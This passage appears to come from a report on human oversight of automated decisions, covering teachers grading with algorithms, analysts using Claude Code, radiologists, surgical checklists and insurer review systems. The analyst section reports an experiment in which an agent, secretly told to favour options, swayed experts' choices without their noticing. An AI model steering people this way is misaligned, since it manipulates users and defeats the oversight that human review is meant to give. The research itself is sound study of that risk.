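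It isn't clear why harshness mattered. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let a harsh score stand because they thought the algorithm was competent and responsible for its decisions. But teachers in their study rated an algorithm's ability lower than a colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient scenario, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a score, so some may have been justifying their choice.

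The teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. People with a fairly low opinion of a machine can still leave its mistakes in place. The students in Skitka's flying task, for example, underestimated their aid but still followed it.

Experience offered no clear protection here either, as the effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The label had a clear effect on harsh scores among teachers with postgraduate degrees and among those confident with technology, but the effect was close to zero among teachers with only a first degree or less confidence. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the uncertainty ranges overlap for some groups.

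No real pupil's grade depended on the answer, and a charity received 50 cents for each completed survey. Teachers might take more care over a pupil they know, but less over the thirtieth exercise of the evening, especially without a list of which answers are correct.

### Analysts whose AI agent took sides

Much professional work can't be fairly scored. A statistician testing whether a programme works has to decide what to measure, whom to include and how to make the comparison, and two competent statisticians may decide differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent can write the code and run the numbers while the expert still makes these decisions.

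In the experiment behind that summary, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested the assumption on 50 analysts with experience in estimating causes and effects. The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical choices and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

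| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

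For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Unknown to the analysts, the agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it (about 86% versus 14%). The agent also swayed analysts who had already taken a side, changing their likelihood of abandoning it by 53 percentage points.

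The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Its preference raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). But the agent had already shaped the analysis. In an unplanned follow-up calculation, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on the analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who resists the agent's recommendation may therefore still reach it through choices that seemed merely technical.

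These analysts weren't making mistakes, because both options were always defensible, and it is often sensible to take advice when two options are about equally good. A persuasive colleague might have swayed them as much. But colleagues have different preferences, whereas thousands of analysts may use the same agent. If that agent has a consistent preference, analysts who used to choose differently from one another could all start to choose the same way, and a reviewer looking for errors would find none.

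The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. They could mostly remember what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An office that asked its reviewers whether they had relied on AI would learn little from the replies. The problem is older than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they did students, but most of the estate agents denied it, while the students admitted it.

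The experiment was small, and Anthropic was studying its own product. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The instruction to favour one side may have made the agent argue harder for that side than an ordinary coding agent, which might set out both options and leave the choice open. Even so, 86% is so far from 50% that these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole effect on the analytical choices.

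### Experts who relied on the machine too little

The largest experiment on radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite problem. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The radiologists had no time limit, but most were paid per case.

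The AI, an algorithm from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average their accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did make them more accurate. The radiologists therefore had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they failed to combine it with the AI's estimates.

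To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who weighs all the evidence correctly. A simplified version of their model is

**log(final odds) = b × AI's evidence + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)**

where the AI's evidence is also on a logarithmic scale. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b and d both equal to 1. If b is larger than d, the person gives the AI too much weight compared with their own judgement, which the paper calls automation bias. If b is smaller, the person gives it too little, which the paper calls automation neglect. The radiologists showed neglect.

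Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds that a patient has fluid on the lungs are one to four, and the AI's result should multiply those odds by 16, making them four to one in favour. A radiologist who gives the result half the weight it should have (b = 0.5) will multiply the odds by four, the square root of 16, and conclude that they are even.

Giving the AI's opinion too little weight could explain why it helped less than it should, but not why it sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who moves too cautiously in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. If the AI's estimate is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, it adds little, and giving it even half weight may be too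 much.

The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when they were unsure themselves. It did harm when its estimate fell in the middle of the range, and when they had already confidently ruled a condition out.

Agarwal and colleagues' results are compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' results on mammograms. Dratsch's study looked at what happened when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while Agarwal's looked at how much weight radiologists gave an AI that was usually better than they were. Someone can give an adviser too little weight overall and still follow some of its bad advice, especially in close cases. Even a perfectly rational person will sometimes make a mistake by following a reliable adviser. The share of wrong suggestions that people accept is therefore not enough to show that they trust the machine too much.

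Doctors also made poor use of a language model in a trial that Sánchez describes. On written cases requiring open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied an AI's conclusions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before their appointment, some patients described their problem to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Copying from these reports should have made the specialists' clinical notes look different from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, but a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets.

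Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct copying, but the result has other possible explanations. Where specialists had seen a report, their diagnoses agreed with it in about two-thirds of cases. Across medical history, diagnosis and tests, they contradicted it in fewer than 6% of cases. Where they neither agreed with it nor contradicted it, they had left that part of the notes blank. If the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes would look the same with or without copying. Nobody inserted errors into the reports, so the trial cannot show what specialists would have done with a wrong one. But these specialists also examined the patient themselves, which gave them evidence that many reviewers lack.

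### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A popular remedy for over-reliance on AI is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This is meant to get them to examine the case themselves and treat the machine's answer as a second opinion. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance.

Schlicker and colleagues expected that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion would help people classify heart sounds too. They had 24 participants classify each recording alone, look at the AI's suggestion and then give a final answer. The other 24 saw the suggestion first. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, the people who had answered first were less accurate, at 52% compared with 65% for the other group. They were also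 no better at noticing that the AI was failing. When asked, eight of them reported it, compared with ten in the other group.

This is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the difference went against the prediction. But it is a reason not to rely on cognitive forcing, since an independent answer ought to be most useful when the system is failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers declined during the experiment, although those answers remained as accurate as before. Cognitive forcing shows reviewers that they disagree with the AI but not which of them is right, and these participants had been told that the AI was right 96% of the time.

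Agarwal and colleagues used a similar procedure in one part of their experiment to measure how radiologists changed their minds. Thirty-five radiologists assessed 50 patients unaided and then again with the AI's estimates, after a much longer gap than in ordinary cognitive forcing. The radiologists still had trouble combining their opinions with the AI's, even though they had formed their own first.

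Having reviewers answer first may have other benefits. It could keep their skills from fading, which Bainbridge feared would happen once a machine does the work. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun using AI routinely, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Unaided answers also provide a record of how often reviewers disagree with the machine. A hospital could track that rate across all its doctors and spot a sudden rise much more easily than each doctor could. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do this general kind of monitoring. The drawback is that answering first takes time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task before the machine can save any work.

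### Warnings, explanations and dividing up the cases

Warnings that AI is unreliable have a poor record among professionals. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Training in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from AI advice comes from small or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

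Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, says in Monash University's press release that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". She wants to show people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme, but the teacher experiment did not test warnings or training. The hiring experiment *Check the box!* offers some support for her view, as participants checked more thoroughly after receiving information about the system's errors. Reviewers can check for a particular kind of mistake if they know about it, whereas a general warning applies equally to every output, including the many that are right.

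Explanations can persuade reviewers whether or not the conclusion is right, though they seem more promising because seeing the machine's reasons should help reviewers find flaws in them. Claude Code gave the analysts honest arguments for whichever option the coin had chosen, and the arguments were persuasive for either option. A reviewer who hears a good case for one option learns little about the case for the other. Turner suggests instructing the agent to point out each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This addresses the problem more directly than a better argument for the agent's preference would, but Turner offers it as a personal working practice and has not tested it.

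Schlicker and colleagues propose that AI systems also show how uncertain they are. Agarwal's radiologists already had that information, because the AI gave a probability for each condition, and they did worse when the probability was middling. A reviewer has to know what to do with an uncertain estimate. These radiologists would have done better to ignore it, but neither their instructions nor the fifty practice examples taught them to.

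Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually keep the AI's evidence separate from the radiologist's, unless radiologists can learn to combine them. In the arrangement they calculate to be best, the AI decides some cases alone, radiologists decide others without seeing its estimate, and radiologists with AI help decide few. This would spare radiologists the estimates that mislead them, but no one would review the AI's individual decisions, so someone would still have to check regularly that it remained accurate on those cases.

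## The surgical safety checklist: boxes ticked and checks made

The surgical safety checklist involves no AI, but it is one of the few checks for which researchers have compared what staff recorded with what they did. Hospitals record whether teams completed the checklist, and researchers have watched or filmed some of the same operations.

### Nineteen items, spoken aloud

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the checklist in 2008. Its 19 items are divided among three pauses. At "sign-in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity and the operation the patient has agreed to, and check for risks such as allergies or heavy bleeding. At "time-out", before the first cut, all team members give their names and roles. The team confirms the patient, the procedure and the place to cut, and the surgeon describes any difficult steps. At "sign-out",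 before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles or sponges are missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

The team has to go through the checklist aloud. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* that the aim is for everyone to know whether the safety steps are being completed. If the surgeon says "left knee" to the whole room, a nurse who has read "right knee" in the notes can object. The nurse would not have that chance if someone silently ticked a box.

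Filling in the paper form requires less of a team than having the conversation. In ACHC's *Surgical Safety Checklist* (2024), a version for hospitals to adapt, the question about whether the anaesthesia machine and medication check is complete has only a "Yes" box. A team that gets a different answer is presumably meant to stop and fix the problem, but the question has no box for recording that it did.

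### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. The fall in complications did not depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room, but this only partly addresses that possibility, because the teams knew about the study either way.

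Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it, so omissions were still common. At one hospital this figure barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the conversations helped in ways that tracking the six steps didn't measure, or perhaps something other than the checklist was responsible.

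Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and their combined reported use never fell below 98%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

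The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit, since the range of uncertainty runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the checklist caused the whole drop of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate, it prevented about 64 deaths in the three months after adoption. But a fall of nearly half, as in the eight-hospital study, is well outside the range.

The two studies conflict less on deaths than they seem to. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in rich countries, which was not significant either. The studies conflict more on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at those four hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario. Ontario's figures came from administrative records, which Urbach and colleagues concede are a worse source than following patients directly. About 60% of the operations in Ontario were day cases,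 in which serious complications are less common.

### Did Ontario test the checklist?

Supporters of the checklist objected that Ontario's figures for its use could not be trusted. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, and The Hospitalist summed up his doubts in the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a critique published by Longwoods, other Canadian authors said they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions". Two of them had led the Toronto site of the eight-hospital study, so they were partly defending their own work.

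Other critics objected that Ontario had required no formal team training and that the evaluation period was short. These objections apply to the eight-hospital study too. Its hospitals introduced the checklist over a week to a month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The researchers began collecting results in the first week of use. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues waited three months, and 97 of their 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the keener ones, did no better than those that adopted it late.

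The objection about self-reported use is harder to answer. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, so Urbach and colleagues could hardly test whether patients did better where teams used it more. The data on deaths came from health records, independently of the checklist forms, so the study is good evidence about Ontario's policy of requiring the checklist and publishing completion rates. It doesn't show what the checklist achieves when teams use it properly. Urbach and colleagues gave a follow-up article on Ontario the subtitle "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", and they accept that poor adherence may explain their result.

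Urbach and colleagues also discuss a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients before the checklist, those with a fully completed one had less than half the odds of dying, while those with a partly completed one did no better. They think selection explains much of the difference, so it is weaker support for doing the checklist properly than it appears. In an emergency, for example, the patient is more likely to die and the team has less time for forms.

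When Urbach and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. Haugen and colleagues published one in 2015, in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not significant. In *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, Roybal, Tsao and colleagues mention a checklist programme in Michigan that reduced neither complications nor deaths. The checklist probably helps where a hospital introduces it with care, though perhaps less than the 2009 figures suggest. Making it compulsory and counting the forms may achieve very little.

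### What observers saw

Leape's suspicion about self-reported use fits what researchers have seen in operating rooms. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that teams at a children's hospital often failed to carry out individual items, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, reports that teams began the checklist in over 90% of cases but varied widely in how much of it they completed, and were worst at sign-out.

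The most direct comparison comes from Copenhagen. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared videos of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records, in which a nurse ticks off a local 28-item version of the checklist. Teams completed an average of 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the videos.

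| Item | Operations where someone said it at the right time (of 45) | Operations where the nurse ticked it (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 15 | 42 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Oxygen monitor working | 1 | 36 |
| Surgical site marked | 0 | 29 |

Some of the gap comes from how the study scored checks rather than from false ticks. Møller and colleagues scored an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff did check the oxygen monitor, but silently. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to meet the study's rule for sign-out. Counting early isn't the same as not counting, but it is a real weakness because a sponge can go missing afterwards.

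Other ticks were false. The records show a sign-out in 42 of the 45 operations, but nine operations had none, so at least six of those entries record a conversation that never took place. The nurses weren't ticking everything automatically, however. In 14 operations they left most of the anaesthetic items blank, and in six they didn't tick the sign-in check of the patient's identity although someone had done it aloud.

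Both the videos and the records showed that sign-in and time-out took place in 100% of cases, so a manager who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong. But half of the time-outs, which had eight items to cover, lasted 42 seconds or less. The study covers a single operating room, so the figures may differ elsewhere. The staff had agreed to be filmed, so they were probably not more careless than usual.

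Saying an item aloud doesn't guarantee that anyone is listening. In *Surgical safety checklist* (2022), Tartaglia and Matos describe an experiment in which Muensterer and colleagues planted errors in the time-outs of 120 operations on children, such as the wrong name, side of the body or allergy. Someone pointed out 54% of the errors. Some people who stayed silent may have noticed the error and assumed it was a slip of the tongue, but a team that lets such slips pass is also likely to miss a real mix-up.

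### How completion records degrade

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists about how the checklist was used in practice. Most said that teams went through it incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. Their accounts help to explain how a checklist can go from an honest record of checks to a list of steps that staff complete without using judgement.

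Ticking a box takes a second, but a proper time-out requires a surgeon, an anaesthetist and several nurses to stop what they are doing at the same time. The nurse with the form may not be able to make them stop. Interviewees described surgeons who refused to take part and nurses who were too intimidated to speak up.

A false tick is also rarely discovered. Most patients are who the team thinks they are, and most sponge counts come out right, so a team can skip these checks many times without harming anyone, and the form looks the same either way. The false entries in Copenhagen were found only because there was a video to compare them with.

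A box left blank because staff skipped the check is visible immediately. One Ontario surgeon said that nurses tended to mark the checklist complete because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". A nurse at another Ontario hospital said there were no consequences for failing to do the checklist. Where both are true, staff who skip a check get into trouble only if they record that they skipped it.

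A hospital can overstate its checklist completion rate without anyone setting out to lie. According to a surgeon in British Columbia, a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. Definitions like this can loosen gradually, especially when the results are public. If neighbouring hospitals report 99%, a hospital that truthfully reports 85% will look less safe, and its managers will want to know what went wrong. The easiest way to raise the figure is to be less strict about what counts as complete.

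These interviews can't show how common false ticks are. Gagliardi and colleagues invited 913 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger complaints than the rest. Some staff also leave boxes blank. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the mandatory form in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% of the forms had every item ticked. Perhaps nobody at that hospital asked about the blanks, in which case its incomplete forms may have been more informative than Ontario's nearly perfect figures.

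Hospitals can also improve the checking itself. ECRI (2014), an American patient safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised checklist adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist without specifying their role. It then adapted the checklist with the people who used it, clarified what each item meant and standardised how teams went through it. These steps changed how staff worked, but higher adherence doesn't by itself show that fewer patients came to harm.

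### Forms for reviewers of AI output

A reviewer who signs a form saying "I have checked this output" faces much the same pressures as the nurse. Signing takes a second, but checking may take several minutes. If most outputs are correct, most unchecked approvals will do no harm and nobody will notice them. An unsigned form will hold up the work or prompt a question from a manager. An office should therefore expect its completion rate to approach 100% whether or not its reviewers check anything.

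Some remedies also carry over. A form can have a box for "not checked", and managers can treat an honest entry as a sign that the reviewer needs more time. The form can also require something that the reviewer can get only by looking, such as the figure in the original document. This requirement should apply to approvals as well as rejections, since participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment flagged fewer figures when flagging meant extra typing. An office can compare forms with behaviour more easily than a hospital can, because software can log which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. A log would identify a reviewer who never opened the source, but not one who opened it and paid no attention.

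But the surgical checklist has advantages that a reviewer's form usually lacks. Many of its items remind staff to do something useful, so even a half-hearted reading may prompt someone to give the antibiotics. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. A box marked "I have checked this output" prompts no comparable action. Most surgical items also have a short factual answer, such as whether the patient has an allergy, while a reviewer may have to judge whether an argument is sound or a diagnosis fits the evidence.

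The person reviewing AI outputs also often works alone. In an operating room, if the surgeon names the wrong side, several people hear it and any of them can object. An office that wanted the same protection would need a second person who knew the case and had time to discuss it, which would cost far more than adding another signature to the form.

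## Health insurers: reviewers measured on speed and on agreement with an algorithm

In many American states, a doctor has to review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. The signature is supposed to mean that a qualified person has considered the patient's case. Journalists have obtained internal documents that show how two large insurers measured the staff who did this work. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, tracked how closely patients' stays in nursing homes matched an algorithm's predictions. Cigna tracked how many cases its doctors handled. Both companies dispute much of the reporting, and patients have sued both.

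### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. Medicare Advantage is an alternative that private insurers run with public money, and in 2023 it covered more than 31 million people. Many of them need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth manages this care for insurers, including Humana and NaviHealth's parent company, UnitedHealth.

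NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of six million earlier patients, according to Ross and Herman's (2023) investigation for the health news site STAT. From these cases, it estimates how long the patient will stay and produces a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative".

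The length of similar patients' stays does not establish how long a patient needs to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that stays also depend on family support and on what people can afford. If earlier patients went home early because they ran out of money, the algorithm will predict shorter stays for patients like them. When Ross and Herman were reporting, NaviHealth had published no study of the accuracy of its predictions.

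Case managers, many of them therapists or nurses, collected the medical records and ran the algorithm. They then either asked for more nursing home time for the patient or recommended that payment stop. Physician reviewers made the final decision.

Several former employees found the algorithm useful. One supported it because it was meant to get patients home sooner, and most patients want to be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Nursing homes also have a history of keeping patients longer than necessary and billing Medicare for it, which is a reason to ask why a patient is still there. The former employees objected to how managers used the predictions after Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

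### The 1% target

According to the internal documents, case managers in 2022 had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 NaviHealth tightened this to less than 1%, which is about four hours on a predicted stay of 16.6 days.

The target, however, applied to patients' combined days rather than to each patient's stay. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, their stays could add up to 101. The 2023 total also included patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and their short stays left case managers some room to let others stay longer.

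Even so, there was little room for a slow recovery. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is 4.6 days. The case manager could keep one patient four days longer if everyone else left on time. Any further extension would require other patients to leave earlier than predicted. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14 extra days.

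A prediction based on similar patients is also a kind of average, so even if it is accurate, some people will need longer and others less. These differences largely cancel out across many thousands of patients, but often don't in a group of 27. If the time patients need varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days, the average for 27 patients will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 days (8 / √27), or 9% of a 17-day stay. A case manager who made every decision correctly would then still miss the 1% target about 46% of the time.

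It therefore matters whether managers looked at each case manager's total or the whole company's. A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target used company-wide data. But one document lists the target among an individual case manager's goals for the year, and a presentation to staff included monthly results against it.

The evidence on discipline comes mainly from former staff, who told STAT that people who missed the target risked losing their jobs. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one of the three former case managers to give her name, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account doesn't show that anyone was fired for missing the target alone.

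UnitedHealth says NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so. According to the company, medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and the tool is a guide to help families and providers plan. The company describes the target as one of several performance measures. It says that if case managers missed the target, supervisors would look into why, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

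Even if the company is right about all of this, the target could still have discouraged case managers from asking for more time, because every long stay worsened a figure that their supervisors watched.

### The physicians who made the final decision

A physician reviewer could have corrected for this pressure by reading the records and granting more time where a patient needed it. In 2021, case managers complained in internal messages that physicians were cutting off coverage for patients the case managers had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". STAT saw these messages, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the supervisor's reply was about only one physician. A senior clinical manager at NaviHealth said the company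 was unaware of the complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

A second reviewer adds less protection if the first has stopped raising objections. Former case managers said most of their requests for extensions failed, when they dared to make them at all. A case manager who expects to be refused, and whose performance figures worsen if the request succeeds, has little reason to ask, and if they don't, the physician sees only a recommendation to stop paying.

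Until November 2023, NaviHealth also barred its frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for certain groups, such as most permanent nursing home residents, and required them to send these requests to a physician. One current and one former employee told STAT that the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth rejected that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. But it also said it didn't know its denial rates, and without them it would have been hard to tell whether the physicians were weighing each case or refusing nearly all of them.

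UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a report that Hoerner (2025) quotes in a submission to North Dakota's legislature. The figures don't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to the targets rather than to other changes after the takeover.

### PxDx: denials in batches

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. It checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a test or treatment isn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. One such claim was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, who had persistent bone pain. The test showed a deficiency, but Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer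 overruled it seven months later.

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx in 2023. According to corporate documents and former Cigna officials, doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

The documents show that Cigna's doctors handled more than 300,000 cases this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor handled 121,000 of them, roughly one working week of signing over the two months. The spreadsheet ProPublica saw doesn't label the cases as denials, but former Cigna doctors said they all were. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

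A doctor can't read a claim in 1.2 seconds, so the catch rate must be close to zero however conscientious the doctor is. The list may often have been right. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created it, said it picked out claims that Cigna was entitled to reject, some of them for care that could harm the patient. He thought reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". If the list was accurate enough, an insurer could defend rejecting claims automatically, but the doctor's signature wouldn't make the decisions any more accurate.

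Skipping the review also made small claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for an inexpensive test was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or around $135 per claim. If a doctor had reviewed each file at the usual cost, Cigna would have lost money.

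Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said it was "incorrect" that doctors can reject cases without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain further. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they never prevent anyone from receiving care. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approves. Even if it approves far more than it marks for denial, that wouldn't change how long doctors spent on the denials.

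### Counting a doctor's minutes

Cigna also measured its doctors' speed in ordinary reviews. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) describe the experience of Debby Day, a medical director who left in 2022. She reviewed recommendations from nurses, not software, but her job was otherwise like that of any reviewer with a queue. Nurses could approve requests themselves, and passed a request to a doctor if they thought Cigna should deny it or weren't sure.

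Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet comparing their output. It gave each kind of case a "handle time", which in early 2022 was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Rucker and Armstrong found that they could reproduce most of the doctors' scores with a simple formula:

**score = total handle time of the cases completed / time worked**

A doctor who spent eight minutes on each case allotted four minutes would score 50%. The formula gave the exact score for 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. At the 2022 handle time, a score of 70% allows about 5.7 minutes per case.

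A wrong decision raised this score as much as a right one. Day described a nurse who had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient whose injury was to the hip. In another case, the file gave a mother's name instead of her newborn's. Finding such mistakes took time, which lowered Day's score. She asked managers how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her.

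Some of the evidence comes from records rather than Day's memory. In a 2019 email, her boss wrote that case volume was one factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. In a recorded call, a supervisor told her that nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but "we need to get your productivity up".

Cigna described Day as a "disgruntled former employee" whose view doesn't represent its other doctors. It said that it forbids doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and that their pay does not depend on denials or handle times. It also said that handle times are averages, not limits, and that the spreadsheet served mainly to plan staffing, though managers might discuss the figures with a doctor whose numbers differed greatly from colleagues'. Cigna called Rucker and Armstrong's copy of the spreadsheet inaccurate, without saying how, and said it was reassessing the spreadsheet's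 use because of the "inadvertent confusion" it had caused.

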